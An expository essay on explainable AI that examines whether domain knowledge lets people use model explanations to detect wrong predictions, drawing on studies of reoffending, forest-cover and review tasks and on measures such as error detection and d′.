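# Domain knowledge and the use of AI explanations to check predictions

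## Explanations, prior knowledge and how error detection is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to users. Much of it deals with assisted decisions, in which a model makes a prediction about a single case, such as a loan, a scan or a house, and a person decides whether to accept it. An explanation is the information the system shows beside its prediction about why it made that prediction. One common hope among researchers is that people who see the reasons will notice when the prediction is wrong.

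Whether explanations help people detect a model's errors may depend on what the reasons are about. Suppose one model estimates a house's sale price and gives floor area as its main reason, while another predicts which tree species covers a patch of mountainside and gives noon hillshade. Most readers can judge the first reason because they know that bigger houses cost more, and they would be suspicious if the model had marked a large house down for its size. Most have no basis for judging the second. Noon hillshade is an index from 0 to 255 of how brightly the midday sun lights the ground at the summer solstice. It is an input in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Covertype* dataset (1998), which describes 30-by-30-metre cells of forest in northern Colorado. A forester might know whether a value of 220 favours spruce or pine.

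Even for home prices, a bad prediction can have sensible reasons behind it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), an experiment on apartment prices, included an apartment that a two-input model priced at $1.19 million, $541,000 too high. An eight-input model overpriced the same apartment by about $450,000. Someone who considered every input a reasonable basis for a price would have found no fault with either model's reasons.

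The claim that people need to know a subject before explanations help them catch mistakes has a weaker and a stronger version. Both can be stated in terms of error detection, the share of wrong AI predictions that a person rejects. Let G(k) be the change in error detection that an explanation produces in people who know the subject, and G(u) the change it produces in people who do not. The weaker version is that knowledge makes explanations more useful, so G(k) is larger than G(u). The stronger version is that explanations are useless without knowledge, so G(u) is zero or negative while G(k) is positive. A single explanation that reliably helped people who do not know the subject catch errors would disprove the stronger version but not the weaker one.

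Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, come close to the stronger version. Verifiability is how far an explanation lets a person establish whether a prediction is correct. They hold that a person can verify an AI's recommendation only with enough task-specific knowledge to recognise a solution. This can be very little knowledge, as in their example of knowing what counts as a valid path through a maze, so the stronger claim is only interesting if domain knowledge means more than understanding the question.

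A study that shows explanations to everyone and compares experts with beginners tests neither version of the claim, because experts might catch more errors even without reading the explanations. If experts reject 60% of wrong predictions with or without explanations, and beginners reject 20% either way, the study would find a large difference due to knowledge even though the explanations had no effect.

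### What an explanation contains

A cited reason is any input, image region, example or statement that an explanation offers in support of the prediction. The experiments repeatedly use four ways of presenting these reasons, and *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared all four. The examples below are invented and involve a model that predicts whether a house will sell for more than $400,000.

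| Type | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much weight each input carries in the prediction | Floor area carries 45% of the weight, the age of the building 20% |
| Feature contribution | How far, and in which direction, each input pushed this prediction | Floor area pushed the estimate up by $60,000; the main road outside pushed it down by $15,000 |
| Nearest-neighbour explanation | Known cases that the model treats as most like this one | Three houses of similar size on nearby streets sold for $410,000 to $430,000 |
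| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction | With 12 square metres less, the model would have predicted a sale below $400,000 |

Feature importance and feature contribution are easy to confuse, but only contribution shows whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. A reader who knows that size raises prices can therefore use contribution, but not importance, to check whether the model has the relationship backwards. Even a large contribution may not determine which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. If the estimate were $500,000, removing a $60,000 contribution would still leave the house above the threshold, so a counterfactual explanation would have to change something more.

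Explanations for text need other kinds of display. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed feature importance by colouring the most influential words in beer and book reviews. For law-school admission questions they used short written arguments instead, because highlighting alone may not show a contradiction.

### Domain knowledge and what studies measure in its place

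Domain knowledge is what a person knows about the subject of the prediction, and it is distinct from AI literacy. An engineer may know that many explanation methods only approximate the model they describe, and so treat the output with caution, without knowing how hillshade affects spruce. In their entry survey, Wang and Yin therefore asked about familiarity with the task separately from technical literacy and knowledge of algorithms.

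Self-rated familiarity is easier to collect than test scores, and researchers often use it as a proxy for knowledge. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022) distinguishes its two decision contexts by how much expertise people think they have, though people can misjudge this. Familiarity may also be with single items rather than a whole subject. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured participants' prior familiarity with the claims they were assessing with an AI system's help, and found that it made no difference to the results. This is weak evidence about domain knowledge, since a person can have heard a claim many times without knowing whether it is true.

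Skill at the task is how often a person gets the answer right alone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. They sorted participants into thirds by unaided accuracy in the five datasets where the same people judged the same cases with and without AI advice. The more skilled participants were still more accurate with advice, but they did not differ systematically from the less skilled in how they used it.

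Skill at a task and knowledge of its domain usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that the intuition people weigh against an AI's advice may rest on domain knowledge, earlier experience of the task or pattern recognition. For example, a walker who recognises a spruce slope on sight could reject a wrong prediction without being able to say whether hillshade was a good reason for that prediction.

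### The usual experiment

A participant sees a case and gives an answer. The participant then sees the AI's prediction, which comes with an explanation for only some participants, and gives a final answer. This repeats over a few dozen cases whose correct answers the researchers know, and the AI is wrong on some of them. In Wang and Yin's version, each participant worked through 32 cases. The forest cover task had 561 participants and the other task had 782.

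The first answer lets researchers see whether the AI changed anyone's mind, and in which direction. It also lets them distinguish participants who rejected a wrong prediction because they found a flaw in the cited reasons from those who already had the right answer and kept it. The second case is common. Berger and colleagues estimate that when people disagreed with a wrong prediction, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show good checking, because people also mostly kept their answers when they disagreed with a right prediction, adopting it only 34% of the time.

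Studies vary this basic design. Bansal and colleagues showed the recommendation immediately and estimated unaided accuracy from a separate group, which gives averages but cannot show whether a particular participant would have been right alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) adds a stage, showing the prediction first and then the explanation, to separate their effects. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 33.67% after the prediction and did not change after the explanation. When it was right, accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The odds ratio for whether the explanation's effect depended on the AI being right was 0.83, but the 95% interval, from 0.37 to 1.86, does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

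### Why accuracy is a poor guide

The obvious score in such an experiment, the share of final answers that are correct, can rise while people get worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and a user works through them once without explanations and once with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 70) | 60 | 67 |
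| Wrong predictions accepted (of 30) | 24 | 27 |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 66 | 70 |
| Error detection | 20% | 10% |

With two options, rejecting a wrong prediction yields the right answer, so the first score is 60 + 6 = 66 and the second is 67 + 3 = 70. Overreliance, accepting a wrong prediction, rose from 24 cases to 27, while underreliance, rejecting a correct one, fell from 10 to 3. The user gained seven correct answers and lost three, so accuracy rose by four points even though error detection halved. A user who accepted every prediction would also have scored 70.

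Error detection has the opposite weakness. Someone who rejected everything would catch all 30 errors and score 30. A useful measure has to capture discrimination, which is how well a person tells right predictions from wrong ones, apart from a general readiness to accept them. The simplest such measure is the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions. Without explanations, the user accepted 85.7% of right predictions and 80% of wrong ones, a gap of 5.7 points. With explanations, the rates were 95.7% and 90%, again a gap of 5.7 points. The explanations made the user more likely to accept predictions but, by this measure, no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

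Many researchers prefer a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. If H is the share of right predictions accepted and F the share of wrong ones accepted, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means a general tendency to accept. In the invented case c moves from −0.95 to −1.50, a large shift towards acceptance, but d′ also goes up, from 0.23 to 0.44. The theory gives more credit for a percentage point near the top of the scale than for one in the middle, so the same gap counts for more. Thirty wrong predictions are far too few to tell such a difference from chance. Still, two reasonable measures of discrimination can disagree about the same user, which is a good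 argument for publishing both acceptance rates.

Real results often need to be split in this way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on people's willingness to follow the advice did not differ measurably between trials where the AI was right and those where it was wrong, and the paper warns against reading the gain as better discrimination. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 conditions with explanations and found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or readiness to accept. Bansal and colleagues' study is closest to the invented case. On beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book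 reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, perhaps because people found most of those mistakes easy to spot.

The same symbols can also stand for different measures. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Their d′ measures how well people told present themes from absent ones, not how well they told good AI advice from bad. Overall accuracy did not differ between the groups, but people who saw AI recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme. This shift was largest when explanations and uncertainty cues accompanied the recommendation (−0.34 on c, against −0.19 for a recommendation alone). Participants with more task knowledge were better at telling present themes from absent ones, but their threshold for accepting a theme was no different.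 Benk and Miller take this to mean that experts are as susceptible as novices, but that is a stretch because all their participants were lay people.

### Complementary performance

Complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is a stricter test than a rise in accuracy. The user in the invented case fails this test because they only match the AI. The teams in the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulated also failed it. In the house-price study, people alone missed the price by $331,000 on average, the model alone by $200,000, and people with the model's help by $232,000. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to defer to it will improve their results, whatever the quality of the reasons.

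Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On beer reviews, the AI scored 84% and unaided people scored 82%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the predicted answer. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but the explanations did not visibly contribute. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed these review data together with an experiment on deceptive text, and found that the two tasks differ substantially in how much explanations add to what people can do without them. Neither task requires specialist knowledge, so a difference in benefit between two tasks is not by itself evidence that knowledge caused it.

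A person who catches an AI's error may still not know the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people who label images with any of 1,000 categories and are 80% and 50% accurate on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both people can always tell whether it is right. They accept its answer when it is and otherwise work alone. They end up 82% and 55% accurate, although both detect 100% of the AI's errors.

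Fok and Weld also object to grading reliance by outcomes. Two loan applicants may be identical on paper and get the same prediction, yet one repays and the other defaults. Accepting the AI's advice then counts as right in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person deferred when the AI was *expected* to do better. That is a fair standard for judging a decision-maker, but it cannot replace error detection when the question is whether people catch mistakes. Their objection does show that error detection has a ceiling, because when chance partly decides the outcome, as with loans and reoffending, even someone with complete knowledge of the subject will miss some wrong predictions.

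## Why checking a stated reason should require knowledge

An explanation can describe exactly how a model reached its prediction and still not help anyone decide whether to accept it. Fok and Weld think this is the usual case. In their view, an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Most research on explanations has had other aims, often faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the process behind the prediction. The full list of weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check a single loan decision. An unfaithful explanation may be more useful. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards, and somebody else can use that justification to check the answer even though it doesn't describe how they reached it.

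### Checking an answer without finding it

Verification helps most when an answer is hard to find and easy to check. Fok and Weld compare such tasks to NP-complete problems in computer science, which nobody knows a fast general way to solve, although anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the dots of a network so that no two linked dots match. Finding a colouring may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, while checking one only requires going through the links.

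A valid colouring proves that the answer is yes, but a colouring with two matching neighbours does not prove that the answer is no, because a different colouring might work. Fok and Weld make the same point about a maze, where an illegal path to the exit does not rule out a legal one. If the AI wrongly answers yes, any colouring it offers must contain a mistake, so a careful user can catch every error of this kind. The user will only sometimes doubt a correct yes, when the colouring offered with it is flawed. If the AI wrongly answers no, it has no colouring to offer, so the user has nothing to check.

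Most tasks fall between those where an explanation can prove the AI's answer correct and those where it can't help the user check the answer. Fok and Weld put tasks at the bottom of this spectrum if their outcomes are unrelated to the recorded inputs or the AI's errors on them are random. A task's position also depends on the person and the explanation, and a small change to the question can shift it. Suppose a user must decide which of a maze's three exits is closest. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the route to the recommended exit would not help much, because the user would still have to find the other two routes, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would. They also expect that highlighting 90% of a path, though not a proof, would make checking easy enough to improve results.

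How an explanation looks on the screen is a poor guide to where it falls on this spectrum. Fok and Weld give two examples that both highlight text. In one, the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, which is enough to verify the answer. In the other, it labels a film review as positive and highlights the writer's praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looked only at the highlights would accept the wrong label.

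Explanations in most experiments are of the second sort. They list influential inputs, and Fok and Weld expect them, at best, to sometimes expose a fatal flaw. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good cause to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such flaws are rare because a wrong prediction can come with a plausible reason, as with the film review. A model can also be right for the wrong reason. The patient may in fact have cancer, and a doctor who rejected the diagnosis because of the highlight would be rejecting a correct answer. A more careful doctor would treat the diagnosis as unproven and read the scan from scratch, but then the explanation would save no time.

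Fok and Weld argue that verification requires task-specific knowledge, but how much it requires varies greatly across these checks. Checking the coloured network requires only a one-sentence rule, which comes with the question. Checking the sentence about Einstein requires reading it and having some confidence in the source, but no physics or geography. Judging the scan requires knowing where the lung ends and how a tumour differs from an artefact, and no wording of the question could supply that knowledge. Fok and Weld also do not think such knowledge is enough. Researchers hoped that users would combine their knowledge with explanations to detect a model's errors, but in the studies that Fok and Weld tabulate, this mostly failed to produce complementary performance.

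### Demonstrability in groups of people

Psychologists met a similar problem much earlier, in groups where one member has the right answer and has to convince the rest. Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos introduced the term demonstrability for this in 1980. As Fok and Weld report it, a problem is demonstrable under four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system, such as a vocabulary or the rules of algebra.
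2. The system contains enough information for a solution.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise and accept a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member with the correct answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

On highly demonstrable problems, one correct member can be enough for the whole group to get the answer right, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". *The more the merrier?* describes how, when demonstrability is low, members who failed to solve the problem may not recognise others' correct solution, and the majority can stay wrong. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* summarises research which found that the strength of the argument predicts whether the majority change their minds, while the speaker's confidence and the bare presentation of the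 right answer do not.

If the AI replaces the member with the answer and the user replaces the others, the third condition is close to the claim about domain knowledge. But it requires less than expertise, because the user only has to recognise a solution, and people can often do that even when they could never have produced it.

The remaining conditions can go unmet no matter how much the user knows. Predictions of reoffending and loan repayment do not meet the second condition, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Fok and Weld class them as judgmental tasks, which may have no demonstrably correct answer, unlike intellective tasks such as puzzles and arithmetic. An AI that offers a list of weights arguably does not meet the fourth condition, since describing how it arrived at an answer does not demonstrate that the answer is right.

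The comparison between groups and AI advice is weakest for error detection. Demonstrability is about getting people to accept a correct answer, but a user checking an AI also has to reject incorrect ones. Someone might recognise every sound argument about house prices and still accept many unsound ones. Even among humans, the concept may not always apply. *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* argues that demonstrability in its current form does not suit lasting teams whose members differ in expertise and whose tasks have many parts. That description fits a doctor using a diagnostic model better than it fits a group of students solving a puzzle.

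### What explanations convey without knowledge of the task

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, try to prove that people need some knowledge of a task before explanations can help them with it. They describe a prediction task by three functions of a case X, such as the recorded details of one house:

f(X) = the true answer

g(X) = the model's prediction

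z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 otherwise

The function f represents the task, g the model and z the model's error. A person has a rough idea of each: which houses sell for more than $400,000, what the model will predict for them, and when the model goes wrong. Error detection concerns z. Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and related every quantitative measure of understanding in them to at least one of the three functions.

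A person's rough versions depend on their intuitions about the task. In the framework, intuitions can be false, and they include both domain knowledge, such as where the prostate lies in a medical image, and looser beliefs, such as that older people are less likely to reoffend.

To show what happens without any intuitions, Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who has to sort texts by topic but understands no human language. If the alien has to guess the model's prediction without seeing it, explanations help. From a highlight on the word "basketball", for example, the alien can learn that the model associates that string of symbols with sport. Now suppose the alien can see the prediction and has to decide whether it is correct. The highlight comes entirely from the model and the text, so it adds no information about the true topic beyond what the model already had. The alien cannot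 tell whether "basketball" is a good reason for "sport". Its best policy is to accept every prediction, so it can never do better than the model. The researchers conclude that, unless we assume something about people's intuitions, complementary performance is impossible on any task that people have not already mastered.

Intuitions can break this deadlock in two ways. A person may judge *relevance*, which is whether the model used the right information. Someone who believes that race should play no part in predicting reoffending will suspect a prediction that relies on it. A person may also judge *mechanism*, which is whether an input is related to the outcome in the way the prediction implies. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because they have many years of education, a user who thinks education makes reoffending less likely has grounds to reject the prediction. In either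 case, the intuition improves error detection only if the model is more often wrong when it relies on the reasons the person rejects. A confident but false belief about education would make the user worse at detecting errors.

The proof depends on several assumptions, and some common explanations do not satisfy them. The most important assumption is that the explanation comes from the model alone. A nearest-neighbour explanation that lists what three similar houses sold for breaks this assumption, because those prices are facts about f. If the model predicts a sale above $400,000 and all three neighbours sold for $350,000, a user who knows nothing about housing can see a conflict. The sentence about Einstein's birthplace also breaks the assumption, because it comes from a biography. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend adding information about the task and the model's errors to explanations,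 for example by telling users how often the model is right when it relies on a particular word.

The proof also assumes that the prediction is the best answer the model can give. This is reasonable, but an explanation could still help a user judge *how likely* that answer is to be wrong. The proof treats the explanation as adding nothing for someone who has both the model and the case, but a user normally has only the prediction. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the model would have made the opposite prediction for a house one square metre smaller. If the model makes more errors on close calls, a user who knows this about models has a reason to be wary, even without domain knowledge. As long as the model gets most close calls right, being wary would not give the user a better answer, but it would help them identify which cases to pass to someone who knows more.

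The theorems also concern single cases and a person whose understanding stays the same. But explanations can teach people about the task as they work. In Lai and colleagues (2020), for example, a model that detected fake hotel reviews highlighted the word "Chicago". This clue seems odd until one learns that the hotels were in Chicago and that people who invent a stay are less likely to mention specific places. A user who worked this out would have learned something about fake reviews, but could not know whether their theory was correct without feedback on the true answers.

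The result from Chen, Feng and colleagues therefore applies when a person is totally ignorant and the explanations come only from the model. Within those limits, it supports the stronger version of the claim. But participants in real experiments are never as ignorant as the alien. People who have never heard of hillshade still know something about sunlight and trees, and the theorems do not establish how much of this knowledge is enough.

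### How much a suspicious reason is worth

A hypothetical example shows the value of being able to judge reasons. An AI is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, and its user knows the subject. The cited reason looks mistaken to this user in 12 of the 30 wrong cases (40%) and 7 of the 70 right ones (10%).

| | Reason looks mistaken | Reason looks sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
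| Prediction right | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

Before the user reads the reason, the chance of an error is 30%. If the reason looks mistaken, the chance rises to 12 out of 19, or 63%. If it looks sound, the chance falls to 18 out of 81, or 22%. The table includes both failures that Fok and Weld describe: 18 wrong predictions with sound-looking reasons (plausible but wrong) and 7 right predictions with mistaken-looking reasons (right for the wrong reason).

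A second user does not know the subject and finds 20% of the reasons odd, whether the prediction is right or wrong. That makes 6 odd reasons among the wrong predictions and 14 among the right ones. The chance of an error is still 30% whether a reason looks odd to this user (6 out of 20) or not (24 out of 80), so reading the reasons doesn't help this user tell which predictions are wrong.

Suppose both users reject every prediction whose reason looks wrong to them, and that each case has two possible answers. The informed user catches 12 errors, rejects 7 correct predictions and ends with 75 right answers, five more than the AI alone. The uninformed user catches 6 errors, rejects 14 correct predictions and ends with 62. The uninformed user still detects 20% of errors, compared with 0% if they had accepted everything. This counts against the stronger version of the claim, taken literally. But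 the user has only become more willing to reject predictions, so that version makes more sense as a claim about discrimination, the ability to tell wrong predictions from correct ones.

The informed user's advantage also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it were wrong in only 10 of 100 cases and the user judged reasons just as well, the reason would look mistaken in 4 of the wrong cases and 9 of the right ones. A prediction whose reason looked mistaken would then have a 31% chance of being wrong, so rejecting it would be a mistake more often than not. With these rates of suspicion, rejecting such predictions is right more often than not only if the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. Below that, a suspicious reason justifies a closer look but not reversing the answer. The same knowledge therefore helps less as models improve, unless the user can follow up a suspicion in some other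 way.

The 40% and 10% depend on both the user's knowledge and whether the model's errors are visible in its reasons. For the overpriced apartment in the previous section, the estimate was bad even though the inputs were sensible. If a model always failed like that, an expert would be no better off than a beginner.

### When the person already knows the answer

Someone who can do a task perfectly has no use for an explanation, since they can already tell whether the prediction is wrong. This is the redundancy objection to the idea that explanations help the knowledgeable most. In the course of their proof, Chen, Feng and colleagues concede that explanations have no practical use for judging a single prediction in *emulation* tasks, their term for tasks on which people already know the right answer, such as recognising everyday objects. Explanations can still help a developer find out why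 a model fails.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* gives the objection a more general form. If software computes an explanation from the details of a case and the model's prediction, then an ideal decision-maker who already has both can gain nothing from it, because the explanation only rearranges what they have. In symbols, with R for the best expected score that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets,

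R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction)

Expecting explanations to help therefore means expecting that people don't use all the useful information in the case. An explanation can help by pointing them to information they haven't already used. The paper measures the remaining room for improvement as R(case) − R(unaided decisions), where R(unaided decisions) is the best score anyone could reach knowing only what people decided on their own.

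Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments fits this account. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews unaided, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the improvement over guesswork that the text made possible. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. On beer and book reviews, the explanations offered little that people had not already used, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Better checking may not explain all of the 10-point gain, because highlighting random words, which gives no reason for a prediction, also raised accuracy in the hotel-review task by 7 points.

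A small experiment by Chen, Feng and colleagues suggests that people may pay little attention to reasons once they have a view of the answer. Participants saw a person's age and education, along with an invented prediction of whether that person earned more than $50,000. The analysis covers 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the prediction matched the person's education, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% if it highlighted age. When the prediction went against the person's education, they agreed 22.14% of the time with education highlighted and 25% with age highlighted. Changing the cited reason moved agreement by 3 to 7 percentage points, while changing the prediction moved it by 59 to 69. The predictions had no true answers to check them against, so the experiment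 cannot show whether anyone became better at catching errors.

Taken together, the alien and the person who has mastered the task suggest that explanations help most at some intermediate level of knowledge. A toy model makes the shape clear. Let q, between 0 and 1, be how much of the subject a user knows. Assume that every wrong prediction comes with a flawed reason, that the user recognises the flaw with probability q, and that they would have rejected the prediction unaided with probability q as well. If the two are independent, the explanation adds

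q(1 − q)

to error detection. The gain is zero for someone who knows nothing, 25 percentage points at q = 0.5, and zero again for someone who knows everything.

The position of the peak depends on how much harder it is to solve the task than to recognise a bad reason. If the chance of rejecting the prediction unaided is only q², the gain becomes q(1 − q²), which peaks at 38 points when q is about 0.58. At q = 0.9 the gain is still 17 points, compared with 9 in the first version. These figures depend on the assumptions, but they illustrate why the third condition of demonstrability matters, since explanations remain useful to fairly knowledgeable people when recognising a solution takes much less knowledge than producing one.

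Fok and Weld's argument also contains a reply to the redundancy objection, which is that checking can be quicker than solving. A surveyor who could value any house in an hour may have only three minutes for each. An explanation that exposes a bad valuation in one minute is useful to her, even though she could have found the error herself in an hour. The toy model should therefore use the chance that she would have caught the error without the explanation in the time available, which may be well below her chance with a full hour.

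*Explanations are a Means to an End* goes further and disputes that an explanation has to support verification at all. A sign that the model is unreliable on a certain kind of case doesn't prove whether a given prediction is right, but it may prompt a knowledgeable person to rely on information the model lacks. Someone who has seen the damp in the house would benefit from this. A beginner would get the same warning but have little knowledge to use instead.

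If the benefit does peak at partial knowledge, a study that compares only beginners with experts could be misleading about either version of the claim. Explanations might help neither the beginners, who cannot judge the reasons, nor the experts, who catch the errors anyway. The study would then show no effect of knowledge, even though people with partial knowledge might have benefited a great deal.

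## Experiments comparing familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can vary what people know without recruiting experts by giving ordinary people two tasks, one on a subject most people know something about and one on a subject they don't. If explanations help on the first task but not on the second, knowledge is one possible reason. Wang and Yin published a comparison of this kind in 2021. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other was to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge of the reoffending task.

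### Reoffending and forest cover

Each task had five groups. The control group saw only the model's predictions, and the other four groups also saw feature importance, feature contribution, nearest-neighbour or counterfactual explanations. (The table of studies in Fok and Weld lists both tasks under feature importance alone.)

Wang and Yin took three properties of a good explanation from earlier research. It should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when the model is uncertain, and support calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on the model as much as is warranted.

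An exit survey tested understanding by asking objective questions about the model and asking participants how well they felt they understood it. Questions about a model need not require knowledge of crime or trees. Like the alien imagined by Chen, Feng and colleagues, a participant could learn that a model gives a lot of weight to elevation without knowing whether it should.

Recognising uncertainty is a matter of responding to the model's confidence, which was high in some of the 32 cases and low in others. Participants who can tell when the model is unsure should accept more of its confident predictions than of its hesitant ones. If A is the share of predictions they accept, the size of this response is

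U = A(high confidence) − A(low confidence)

and an explanation helps if U is larger in the group that sees it than in the control group. Domain knowledge is not strictly necessary here either. If a display shows one input pushing the estimate up by 10 points and another pushing it down by 9, anyone can see that the case was close.

To assess calibrated trust, Wang and Yin distinguished appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Overtrust and undertrust correspond to overreliance and underreliance, while appropriate trust means accepting a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one. Because both tasks were yes-or-no questions, the share of cases with appropriate trust equals participants' accuracy, which can rise even as they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Only overtrust directly reflects whether people caught those mistakes.

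In the reoffending task, feature contribution explanations had more of the three desired properties than the other types. Counterfactual explanations did not seem to improve calibrated trust, although some researchers favour them because they resemble the way people explain decisions to each other. In the forest cover task, many of the explanations had none of the three properties.

The claim about domain knowledge would predict this pattern, but the forest cover result may be too negative to fit it well. The explanations had none of the properties, so they did not even improve people's understanding of the model, which the alien could have gained from them. Being unable to judge the model's reasons does not account for that failure. Participants may have found a list of unfamiliar measurements hard to remember, or they may have stopped reading it. Either would be an obstacle to using explanations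 on unfamiliar subjects, but not the one that Chen, Feng and colleagues analysed, and a clearer display might remove it even if participants learned nothing about forests.

The claim that explanations are useless without domain knowledge is stronger than a claim about "many" explanations. It would be true only if every type of explanation failed to improve error detection on the forest cover task.

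### What a lay reader can say about each display

Two hypothetical displays show why feature contribution might work better for reoffending. In the first, the model's average estimate is a 45% chance of reoffending, and the three inputs lower it to 40%, so the model predicts that the defendant will not reoffend. In the second, the average estimate is a 46% chance of spruce or fir, and the inputs lower it to 42%, so the model predicts another type of tree.

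| Task | Input and contribution | What a lay reader could say |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Age 21: +9 points | Sounds right, since young people seem more likely to reoffend |
| Reoffending | Four earlier offences: −12 points | Looks backwards, because a long record should raise the risk |
| Reoffending | Minor charge: −2 points | Plausible, and too small to matter |
| Forest cover | Elevation 3,200 metres: −11 points | Perhaps a vague doubt, if the reader associates firs with mountains |
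| Forest cover | Noon hillshade 220: +4 points | Nothing, except that the place is bright at midday |
| Forest cover | 300 metres from water: +3 points | A guess in either direction |

Both displays have the same flaw, which is that the largest contribution pushes the estimate in the wrong direction. Without it, the first estimate would be 52% and the second 53%, and both predictions would change. Most people could find the flaw in the first display, but finding it in the second requires knowing that spruce and fir dominate Colorado's high forests.

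Even for the informed reader, a backwards line is weaker evidence than it looks. In a simple additive model, each input has a fixed weight, and its contribution to a case is

weight × (value in this case − average value)

If the model has the wrong sign on the weight for earlier offences, that factor pushes the prediction in the wrong direction in almost every case, including those where the prediction is right. A reader who rejected every prediction whose explanation showed this error would reject almost all of them. They would have found a flaw that a developer would want to know about, but they would be no better at telling the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. To do that, they would have to look for cases where the error is large enough to change the answer.

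A model may also make real mistakes about reoffending when no line of its explanation is flawed, as with the overpriced apartment. A 21-year-old with four earlier offences may not reoffend, even though the model correctly treated both age and record as raising the risk.

*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, the 2022 journal version of the study, covers three experiments and two levels of model complexity. When people knew more about the task, feature contribution still had more of the desired properties with a complex model. This could have turned out otherwise, because contributions are harder to interpret when inputs interact. For example, a model's usual estimate of reoffending might be 40%. Youth alone raises it to 50%, as does a long record alone, but the two together raise it to 80%. One common method credits each input with its average effect over all the orders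 in which the inputs could be added. Youth adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its contribution is 20 points, as is the record's.

The display would then show two contributions of +20, but half of the 40-point rise comes from the combination of the two factors, which the display does not show separately. A lay reader could agree that being young and having a long record should each raise the risk without knowing whether the two together should raise it so much more than either alone. The journal version therefore shows that the advantage of feature contribution did not depend on having a simple model, but it does not show that readers were checking everything that mattered in the complex one.

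### What else changes with the task

Wang and Yin conclude that the effects of explanations differ greatly between tasks on which people have different levels of expertise. This is a fair description of the results, but showing that expertise caused the difference would require ruling out every other difference between predicting crime and identifying trees. Even between familiar tasks, explanations can differ in how much they help, as they did between the hotel reviews and the beer and book reviews.

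The tasks may differ in how much chance affects the outcome, as well as in familiarity. Whether someone reoffends depends on events over the next two years, while the trees in the unfamiliar task are already standing. This should make the model's errors harder to catch on the familiar task. Suppose that only 20% of the model's errors about reoffending come with a flawed reason, and that an informed reader recognises every flaw. The explanation can then raise the share of errors the reader catches by at most 20 percentage points. If 60% of the errors on another task came with a flawed reason, a reader who recognised only a third of the flaws could gain the same 20 points. A study would then find identical benefits even though one reader recognised flaws three times as often as the other. With other numbers, it could find a large difference in benefit between readers who were equally good at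 recognising flaws.

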